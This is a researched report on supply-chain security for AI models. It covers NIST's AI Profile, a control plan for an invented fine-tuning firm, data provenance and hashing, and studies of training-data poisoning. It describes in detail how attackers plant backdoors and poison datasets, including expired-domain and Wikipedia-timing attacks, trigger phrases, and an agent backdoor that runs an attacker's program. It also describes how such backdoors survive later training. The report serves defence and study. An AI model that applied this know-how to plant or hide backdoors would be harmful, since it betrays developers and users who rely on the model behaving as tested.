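Several proposals from the January 2024 workshop have close counterparts in the Profile. Those parts of the Profile may not have come from the workshop, though, because NIST also drew on public comments and its own earlier publications.

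| Speaker | Suggestion | Nearest text in the Profile | Task priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryland | Weights need no direct human access | PS.1.1: permit only indirect access; consider preventing all human access | High |
| Ryland | Large models cost too much to rebuild often, so be ready to roll back | RV.2.2: take account of the time and expense of rebuilding; set criteria for stopping use and for rolling back | High |
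| Ryland | Reuse the existing data classification scheme | PO.1.2: consider reusing or expanding it | High |
| Beveridge | Restrict access to models and training data as well as code | PS.1.1, PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 | High |
| Beveridge | Scan models for backdoors | PW.7.2: scan all models for malware, backdoors and other security issues | High |
| Beveridge | Sign models | PS.2.1: provide hashes or digital signatures | Medium |
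| Beveridge | Ban pickle | PW.6.1: consider safer ways of saving models | Low |
| Beveridge | Add protections for models in use | Outside the scope | None |

The proposed pickle ban was weakened the most in the final text, which names no file format and presents its advice as something to "consider" under PW.6.1, one of only five low-priority tasks. A ban would have singled out one technology, which the SSDF generally avoids. The low rating is still hard to defend, because switching to a format that cannot carry instructions removes a serious danger with little effort. PW.4.4, a high-priority task that includes scanning acquired models before use, gives developers some protection, but a scan helps only if it recognises the malicious code. Companies would do better to raise the priority of PW.6.1 themselves, as the Profile allows.

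The high rating for backdoor scanning has the opposite problem, because the recommendation lists backdoors with malware as though one kind of scan could find both. A scanner can compare malicious code with known patterns, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code to compare. An auditor who receives a clean scan report should ask what the scan checked for.

IBM asked NIST to assign duties to model makers, system builders and buyers. Booth and colleagues define the three roles but leave the parties to agree on who does which tasks. That suits a company that can negotiate with the supplier of the model it is buying. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model usually has only a licence, in which the publisher promises little about security, and so has to check the model alone.

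### A plan for the fine-tuning company

The hypothetical company should begin with a threat model, a high-priority task (PW.1.1). The main dangers are that someone altered the base model before the download, that some of the 50,000 examples are poisoned, and that someone changes or copies the weights before release. The table lists ten tasks that address these dangers, with owners given as roles. In a small firm one person may hold several roles, but whoever trains the model should not also approve it.

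| Task and NIST's priority | Owner | Action | Evidence an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.4.4, check acquired components (high) | Machine-learning lead | Compare the base model's hash with the publisher's, then scan and test the model on an isolated machine | Both hashes and the source of the publisher's; scan and test reports dated before the first training run |
| PW.6.1, use safer build tools (low) | Machine-learning lead | Refuse pickle files and save the release as safetensors, a format that holds numbers and labels but no instructions | The rule that blocks pickle; the result of trying to import a harmless pickle file |
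| PW.3.2, track data provenance (medium) | Data lead | Record the source, date and edits for each example, and mark unknown origins | The register; the original records for a random sample |
| PW.3.1, analyse data before use (high) | Data lead | Run automated checks; have people read every flagged example and a random sample of the rest | Settings and output of the checks; reviewers' notes; removed examples, with reasons |
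| PS.1.2, protect data (high) | Platform engineer | Freeze the approved dataset so that the training job can read it but not change it | Permissions; the dataset's hash at approval and at the start of training |
| PS.1.3, protect weights (high) | Platform engineer | Give access only to the training and evaluation services; require two people to approve any export | Accounts with access; export approvals; what happens when an engineer tries to download a checkpoint |
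| PO.5.3, monitor development (high) | Security lead | Set alerts for large outbound transfers, unusual reads of the weights and changes to configuration | Alert rules; the record of a drill in which a colleague copied a dummy file |
| PW.8.2, test and document results (high) | Evaluation lead | Repeat the security and safety tests on the exact files that will ship | Pass marks dated before the tests; results with the hash of the tested files |
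| PS.2.1, let users verify the release (medium) | Release engineer | Sign the weights, tokenizer, configuration and documentation | A signature that the auditor checks on a freshly downloaded copy |
| RV.2.2, plan responses (high) | Product owner | Write down what would lead the company to withdraw the model or return to an earlier one | The criteria; an archived earlier version; the report of a rehearsal |

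Much of the evidence is useful only in combination. If the dataset's hash at the start of training differs from its hash at approval, the data changed after the checks, so even a spotless screening report describes a different dataset. Likewise, the evaluation results are of little use unless the tested files and the published files have matching hashes.

An auditor can test the provenance register by tracing a random sample of entries back to the original records. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Tracing 300 records might take a few days, which seems reasonable for a model that the company will release publicly.

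Under PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues also recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict access to people who are already allowed to see that data. If the company applied this restriction to a model trained on customer requests, it could not publish the model. The company should either remove the sensitive details before training or keep the model private, and record who made the decision.

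Under its response plan, the company can take down the download page, warn users and switch its own assistant to an earlier model, but it cannot recall copies others have already made. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one offered only as a hosted service.

The remaining 38 tasks still apply. Some, such as training staff, cover the whole organisation, and the company may already do them. For each task it postpones, a dated note giving the reason is enough to show an auditor that the company postponed it deliberately.

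### "What" without "how"

PS.1.3 includes protecting model weights but does not specify which settings an engineer should change. Booth and colleagues acknowledged that their recommendations describe the "what", and wrote that NIST was considering adding a column of implementation examples for the "how".

NIST presents the Profile as a starting point for planning, not a checklist, and says organisations should weigh risk, cost and feasibility and adapt it to their own case. This is reasonable because a two-person team adapting a small model needs different controls from a laboratory guarding weights worth billions of dollars, and detailed instructions from 2024 would already be out of date in places. The SSDF's outcomes can also fit into an organisation's existing development process.

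For all but the profile's six new tasks, developers can turn to the SSDF's examples, many of which transfer easily. One example is to have a code owner approve every change that others make, and a company could appoint a dataset owner in the same way. SSDF 1.1 has no examples for the new tasks (PO.5.3, PS.1.2, PS.1.3 and the three in PW.3) because it doesn't include those tasks. The 2025 draft of version 1.2 doesn't add them either, so developers get the least help where AI differs most from other software.

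The Profile's flexibility also makes claims of compliance hard to interpret. Since organisations may omit items, two companies can truthfully say that they follow the Profile even if one never screened its data. In the SSDF draft, Booth and colleagues also leave each organisation to define terms such as "sensitive data" and "qualified person". A buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim to follow the Profile until the supplier produces its list of tasks, its reasons for omitting others and the supporting evidence.

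Other organisations have explained part of how to apply the SSDF. In autumn 2025 CIS and SAFECode, an industry association for software security, published a guide with a spreadsheet of specific activities and the records each should produce. In *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices*, Lipner (2026) announced a revision with more on AI and noted that the guide is the basis for a new standard from ETSI, a European standards body. CIS emphasises evidence over self-attestation, and lists threat models, workflow records, test results and root-cause analyses as things an assessor can inspect. The guide answers the objection for ordinary software, but a model developer would probably still have to devise its own version for the AI-only tasks, as in the table above.

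NIST also hoped that others would adapt the SSDF to particular uses and publish their own profiles. It knew of no third-party profiles, according to its project page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, last updated in April 2026.

### The Profile's present force

No law ever required private companies to follow the Profile. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, but NIST has kept the document as a final publication, and private organisations can still use it.

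The SSDF had more force, through government purchasing. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, told agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reports that OMB and CISA released a common form for these statements in March 2024, four months before NIST finished the Profile.

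OMB ended the government-wide duty on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency must now set its own requirements according to risk and keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. Agencies may still use the old form, refer to the SSDF or require a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The memorandum does not name the Profile or mention AI models. A company selling an AI assistant to three agencies could therefore face the old form at one, a new questionnaire at another and no questions about development at the third.

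SAFECode disputed that the form was a burden, saying that producers only had to state that they followed certain practices, without writing a document to prove it, and that one statement was valid for the whole government. Its main complaint had been that the form covered only part of the SSDF. It now urges agencies to base any requirements on the SSDF, because separate demands from each agency would take time away from building secure software.

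Neither side offered figures. SAFECode's view is based on organisations with mature security programmes, and a small supplier may have found the form harder. SAFECode's argument for a common baseline is still convincing, since few agencies have the staff to write good requirements themselves. But relying on a signature made the form easy to complete and also weak evidence that anybody did the work. AI security has therefore mainly lost a shared vocabulary in contracts, which agencies can choose to restore.

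NIST has also been revising the SSDF itself in response to Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed in June 2025. The draft of version 1.2, dated 17 December 2025, adds two practices. PO.6 is to keep improving security processes, for instance by updating scanners as threats change and revisiting past decisions not to fix something. PS.4 is to make updates robust by testing them thoroughly, releasing them in stages and keeping a way to roll them back. Both suit models well. For example, the invented company could release a new version of its assistant to a few customers first and keep the old one running.

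NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but its project page still listed version 1.1 as the final version on 13 April. Contracts should specify which version applies. AI developers will need the Profile's extra tasks with either version.

### Newer duties and commitments

The rules that now carry more weight than the Profile apply mostly to developers of the largest models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The chapter's measures for unreleased weights include a register of every device that stores them and alerts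 when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device. These measures are more specific than anything in PS.1.3. The security commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law does not set a level of protection, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

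Both regimes use the amount of computation in training to decide which models their security duties apply to. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. If the 50,000 fine-tuning examples average 1,000 tokens each, one pass over them adds about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three millionths of the original training. The invented company would therefore have no security duties under either regime for this model, and the Profile remains the most detailed public list for such a company to work from.

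## Collecting training data and keeping it unaltered

A model producer should be able to show where each training example came from and that nobody has altered it since it was approved. The records have to start with the first download, because a web page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone asks about it. The invented company's 50,000 examples include 30,000 customer requests with the answers staff gave, 12,000 questions and answers from public web pages, 4,000 examples from a labelling contractor (a firm whose workers write or grade examples), 2,000 licensed from a publisher of technical manuals, and 2,000 from another language model.

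### From the source to the training run

The company should take six steps, in this order:

1. Record the source. Each entry gives the web address or supplier, the date, the licence and the person who approved it. The list of contents in Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry group's guide, also includes version numbers and the number of tokens from each source.
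2. Take a snapshot. The company saves the text itself, since a link may lead to something else tomorrow.
3. Hash the snapshot before anyone cleans it. The company computes one hash per example and one for the whole list. With SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is 32 bytes long, the 50,000 hashes take up 1.6 MB. They belong in a different place from the data, because an intruder who can write to both could change an example and its hash together.
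4. Restrict write access. Cleaning scripts read the original and write a new file, and nobody can overwrite the original. OWASP recommends separate storage areas for data from outside, for data engineering and for training, so that an intruder in a less protected area cannot reach the data that training will use.
5. Log every transformation. Each entry gives the hash of the input, the version and settings of the script, the hash of the output, and the number of examples before and after.
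6. Recheck the hashes before each run. The training job refuses to start if any of them differs.

The log is useful because it lets you compare each step's output with the next step's input. If the script that removes names wrote a file with one hash, and the script that removes duplicates then read a file with a different hash, somebody changed the data in between.

The log should also cover the sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each source. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of drawing 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An intruder who swapped the last two figures would change the resulting model without altering the data, so its hashes would still match.

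### What the security agencies recommend

The fullest government advice on these steps is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced the release in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

To track where data came from, NSA recommends a signed database with an append-only ledger, which people can add to but not rewrite, so that no single person can secretly change the history. The original data should carry a digital signature, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. These signing requirements apply to fine-tuning examples and human feedback as well as pretraining data. The signatures should use methods that would prevent a future quantum computer from forging them. For storage, the agencies recommend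 strong encryption and devices certified to a US government standard, FIPS 140-3. If someone crops or otherwise permanently changes an item, the result is added to the database as a new entry. The developer checks the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, aborts the run and audits the whole database.

The ledger and the signed revisions are probably the most useful to a small company, because they show who changed what. Quantum-resistant signatures matter less for a dataset that will be out of date in two years.

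The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring data and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. This is a weak assurance, because a supplier who never looked for compromised data could truthfully sign the certificate. NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets for now. The invented company could follow that advice for its own examples, but not for its base model, whose maker almost certainly trained it on web crawls.

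The joint supply-chain guidance of March 2026, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) first published in October 2025, refers readers to the May 2025 document for data security and adds advice on suppliers. ASD tells organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and to write security requirements and the division of responsibilities into contracts. It says that methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

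### Two attacks on data from the web

Much of this advice responds to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether an outsider could get chosen content into a real training set. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the effects.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their maintainers from distributing the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures later and may receive something different from what the maintainer saw. Deliberately exploiting this gap is called split-view poisoning. An attacker can do it without breaking into a website, by buying a domain name that expired when its owner stopped paying. The buyer then controls everything at the domain's old addresses.

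To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in the meantime, so $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images on the day it was released.

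To find out whether people still download from old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived, returning an error instead of a picture. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in that dataset, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The closest case was a domain trader who answered every image request with an advertisement.

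In the other attack, frontrunning, the attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes or hours. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a malicious edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that copy permanently. In 2022 the copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours after the start one time would be copied about five hours after the start the next time.

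Carlini and colleagues tested this without editing anything. They compared their predictions with which edits each published copy included, and concluded that an attacker could usually time an edit to within an hour of the right moment. From 18 months of edit history, they estimated that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They then calculated, for each article, the chance that an edit would be copied before editors reverted it, and found that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the published copy. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%, partly because smaller sites have more predictable copying times.

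The NSA repeats the 6.5% figure, saying attackers "would be able to" achieve it. Carlini and colleagues expected a real attacker to fall well short of it because of editing speed limits and account bans. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few particular articles could keep trying.

### What maintainers have done since

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of each item with its address, so that users can discard anything that has changed. After the researchers' warning, six of the ten datasets adopted SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Hashes help only if somebody checks them. Two older datasets of faces already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for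 each, only one checked them.

To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while editors review recent changes. They calculated that random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles if editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism (1 − 2.5/24). Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has since changed its system, though not necessarily for this reason. It no longer produces its database files on the old twice-monthly schedule, according to a reply on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. According to Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia also labels the old article dumps as deprecated and offers a replacement built from a central table of page histories.

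Changing the schedule does not in itself keep out malicious edits, because a copy can still include changes too recent for anyone to have reviewed. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for large users, lets customers choose when to refresh their data, which hides the date from an attacker but gives editors no extra time to review changes. A careful developer would wait a few days after taking a copy and then remove any revision that editors had reverted in the meantime.

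### Checking 12,000 pages against a hash list

The invented company's 12,000 web examples come from a public dataset that lists each page's address and a hash of its question and answer. The maintainers left the rest of the page out of the hash because a new advertisement there would change the result. The company downloads the pages, extracts the text with the same version of the program the maintainers used, hashes it, and compares the results. Of the hashes, 11,640 match, and the company drops the 360 examples (3%) whose hashes do not.

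Suppose a hash check finds that 360 of a team's 12,000 pages have changed. On 354 of them the changes are harmless, such as corrected spelling mistakes or an updated version number. The other six are on an expired domain whose new owner has rewritten the answers to recommend unsafe software. The hash check catches all six in a few minutes of computing, without anyone having to recognise a bad answer. If the team had read a random 300 pages instead, it would have had only a 14% chance of seeing even one of the six.

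Dropping the changed pages removes 354 good examples, or 0.7% of the full dataset. That loss is small enough to accept, but it isn't random. Pages that people keep up to date are the most likely to change, so dropping them leaves the dataset with a larger share of neglected pages with stale answers. The team should check whether the dropped examples share a topic, because the assistant may then be weak on it. It should also check whether they share a domain, which would be a reason to find out who owns it now.

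Alternatively, the team could review the 360 pages as new data and hash whatever it accepts. At two minutes a page, this would take 12 hours. The reviewers would have to judge the current text without comparing it with the old version, because a hash can show that a page changed but not what changed.

A 3% failure rate is also optimistic for an old list. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. At that rate the company would keep about 4,550 of its 12,000 examples, and dropping everything that had changed would no longer be sensible. For images, some developers use perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same hash. The company would do better to keep its own snapshot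 from the first download, so that later runs don't depend on the live pages.

### Unchanged since when?

A matching hash shows only that the text has not changed since someone hashed it. If the attacker had bought the domain a week before the dataset's maintainers visited it, all six bad answers would have passed the check. A copy of Wikipedia that contains a malicious edit also has a valid hash. If a site owner removes planted text that was there when the page was hashed, the corrected page fails the check.

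This limit matters most for web crawls, where there is no trusted original to hash. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many open pretraining datasets draw on, stores whatever its crawler receives. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They then added test comments to saved copies, without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the public tools used to build Olmo 3's dataset. The comment survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of that dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages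 to place 250 documents, which other researchers found was enough to plant a backdoor.

The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It still undermines NSA's recommendation to trust a claim in crawled data only if many sites repeat it, because somebody who can post comments automatically on thousands of sites can fake that agreement. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions.

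Some site owners now feed bad data to AI crawlers on purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl's collections from January to June 2026. They also searched the more than 443 million documents that two crawls contributed to FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, and found one page. So far the quantities are tiny, but ordinary cleaning is not a reliable way to keep them small. Poison Fountain, one of the tools, generates faulty text and program code. About two-thirds of the code samples the researchers checked by hand had defects, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

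Poison Fountain also generates new content for every request, so a list of known bad hashes would never match its output. A record of where each page came from is more useful here, because it lets a developer remove a whole site once somebody exposes it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found the addresses they traced in public posts.

### Licensed, contracted, customer and generated data

A company that licenses data can ask the publisher for a trusted original. The publisher should supply a signed list of hashes separately from the files, so that someone who tampers with the delivery cannot also replace the list. The contract should require the publisher to report later corrections and to disclose where it got the material. Without that disclosure, the company may be paying for text that a subcontractor copied from websites the company was trying to avoid. If the delivery includes a script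 for loading the data, the company should treat it as outside code.

A labelling contractor's workers create the data themselves, so the company has no earlier original to compare it with. The company can hash each delivery on arrival to detect later changes, but this won't reveal damage already done by a careless or bribed worker. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that human reviewers may introduce errors by accident or on purpose. Each example should therefore carry a code for the worker who wrote it and the version of the instructions they followed, so that the company can withdraw one person's work without discarding all 4,000 examples. Having a second worker independently grade 200 of them would give an early warning of problems. Rankings of answers need even more care, because a ranking that favours the worse answer has the same valid format as an honest one. OWASP recommends version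 control for such feedback, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying it.

Customer requests may be less safe than they seem. They come from the company's own systems, but anyone who can open an account can write one, and an attacker could open fifty accounts. NSA says developers should protect user feedback to the same standard as training data. The company could limit the number of examples per account and store a pseudonym for each account, so that it can find every example from a suspicious customer. It also needs permission to use the requests. The original export, which contains names, should be open to far fewer people than the masked version used for training.

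Deletion requests conflict somewhat with a ledger that nobody may rewrite. If a customer withdraws consent, the company has to remove the text, but it also wants to keep the dataset's history. It can do both by keeping the text in ordinary storage and putting only random identifiers and hashes of whole dataset versions in the ledger. Deleting examples then creates a new version with a new hash and a logged reason, and the next training run uses that version.

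For text generated by another model, the company should record the model's name and exact version, the prompt, the settings and the date. It must also save the output, because the same prompt may produce different text next time. If the model was rewriting a document, the company should record that document too. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as strings of nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims in new wording, which a hash of the original would not match. If one of the manuals turned out to contain such a claim, the company would need to find every example generated from that manual.

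## Screening training data for poisoned examples

Screening means looking for poisoned examples before training starts. It helps the company decide which examples to approve, whereas matching hashes only show that nobody has changed an example since the company approved it. Screening works well against crude poison but badly against careful poison, so the remaining risk depends largely on how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

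### How a few examples create a backdoor

Suppose a worker at the labelling contractor adds 60 examples in which the customer's question contains a made-up phrase and the answer recommends an unsafe download. Training adjusts the weights to make the planted answers more likely. The other 49,940 examples pair ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so training error falls most if the model links the bad answer to the phrase. The assistant then behaves normally until somebody types the phrase, which is called the trigger.

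The clean examples do little to undo this link, because the phrase never occurs in them. Adding another 50,000 clean examples would halve the poison's share of the dataset without contradicting anything the model had learned from it. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter more than their share. Researchers running earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, or 100,000 documents in a dataset of 100 million. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough in a dataset of any size, a bigger dataset offers no protection and is harder to inspect.

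### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this idea up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

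Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining, without fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the text it generated. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

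The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Their spread across training steps also mattered a little. When many of them fell in the same step, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning depends on the number of successive adjustments to the model.

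The fine-tuning runs are closer to the invented company's situation. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the attack. The formula that they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate,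 which sets the size of each adjustment, made a bigger difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

In the study, 250 documents made models produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and does limited harm. The study did not show that 250 documents can produce any behaviour in any model. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The largest model tested was less than a fifth the size of the invented company's base model. Anthropic also argued that attackers' main difficulty had always been getting text into a training set, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents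 could make a leading model steal data.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Later studies extended the experiment, and they support that objection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a much more dangerous behavior: making an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer) download and run an attacker's program when its input contained a trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned tokens made up about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

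An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in a message or log, attacks on the largest model succeeded for 10.5% of prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, based on a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish, although a small amount may still have some effect.

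The attack's success rate rose to 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, and the attack worked on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned examples. Success also increased with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models many times bigger.

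The share of poisoned data does matter when an attacker only wants to make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that corrupting part of the training data made models worse at predicting clean text, and that the damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. This kind of attack is harder to carry out in a huge dataset, and easier to notice because it shows up in ordinary tests.

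### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Two studies from 2024, summarised by Souly and colleagues, give mixed evidence on whether the training that follows pretraining removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and these survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted them during pretraining. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived the later training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

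Souly and colleagues' own backdoors were fairly fragile. Continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the switch to German. Training on 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. These examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what behaviour an attacker planted cannot target it as precisely.

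In a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through clean supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate in the largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. The rate had been low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes effective after fine-tuning.

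Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over another, without using a trigger. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made the largest model prefer the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on clean data cut that increase to 2.6 points, and larger models kept a lower share of the effect than smaller ones.

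The wording of the poison may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues planted questions with biased answers. Hu and colleagues got their strongest results from documents that stated a rule in plain prose, as a technical manual might. When they planted sample conversations instead, the success rate with the file-path trigger was only 3.2%. This may be because later training replaces a way of answering more easily than it corrects something the model has learned as fact. If so, the poison that best survives later training also looks the most like ordinary text.

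The type of later training also affects whether a backdoor survives. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined models that already had a backdoor when a developer received them. Clean supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, while reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. The invented company's 50,000 examples may therefore weaken a backdoor inherited from the base model, but the company should not rely on that and still has to test the finished weights.

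### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some poisoned examples contain almost nothing that a filter could recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that they gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned another model, the student, on the lists. The student acquired the preference as well.

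In their experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally failed otherwise. Their explanation is that two copies of a model start with identical weights, so training one to imitate the other's output moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. Most of the signal seems to lie in the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different choices, according to a finding described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). A defender could remove those tokens, but would need to know which traits to compare.

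Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether a shared base model is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to trace the numbers back to the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then found transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the corresponding figures were 19% and less than one point. On this evidence, a shared base model greatly strengthens the effect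 but isn't required.

Ordinary text can carry a trait between unrelated models more effectively than numbers can. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets of short, correct answers that carried a hidden liking for a country, a religion or a politician. One example defines an API as "A software intermediary." Models from several developers picked up the liking after training on such answers. This matters to the company because another language model wrote 2,000 of its examples. The company should find out which base model that model came from, and be most careful if its own model has the same base.

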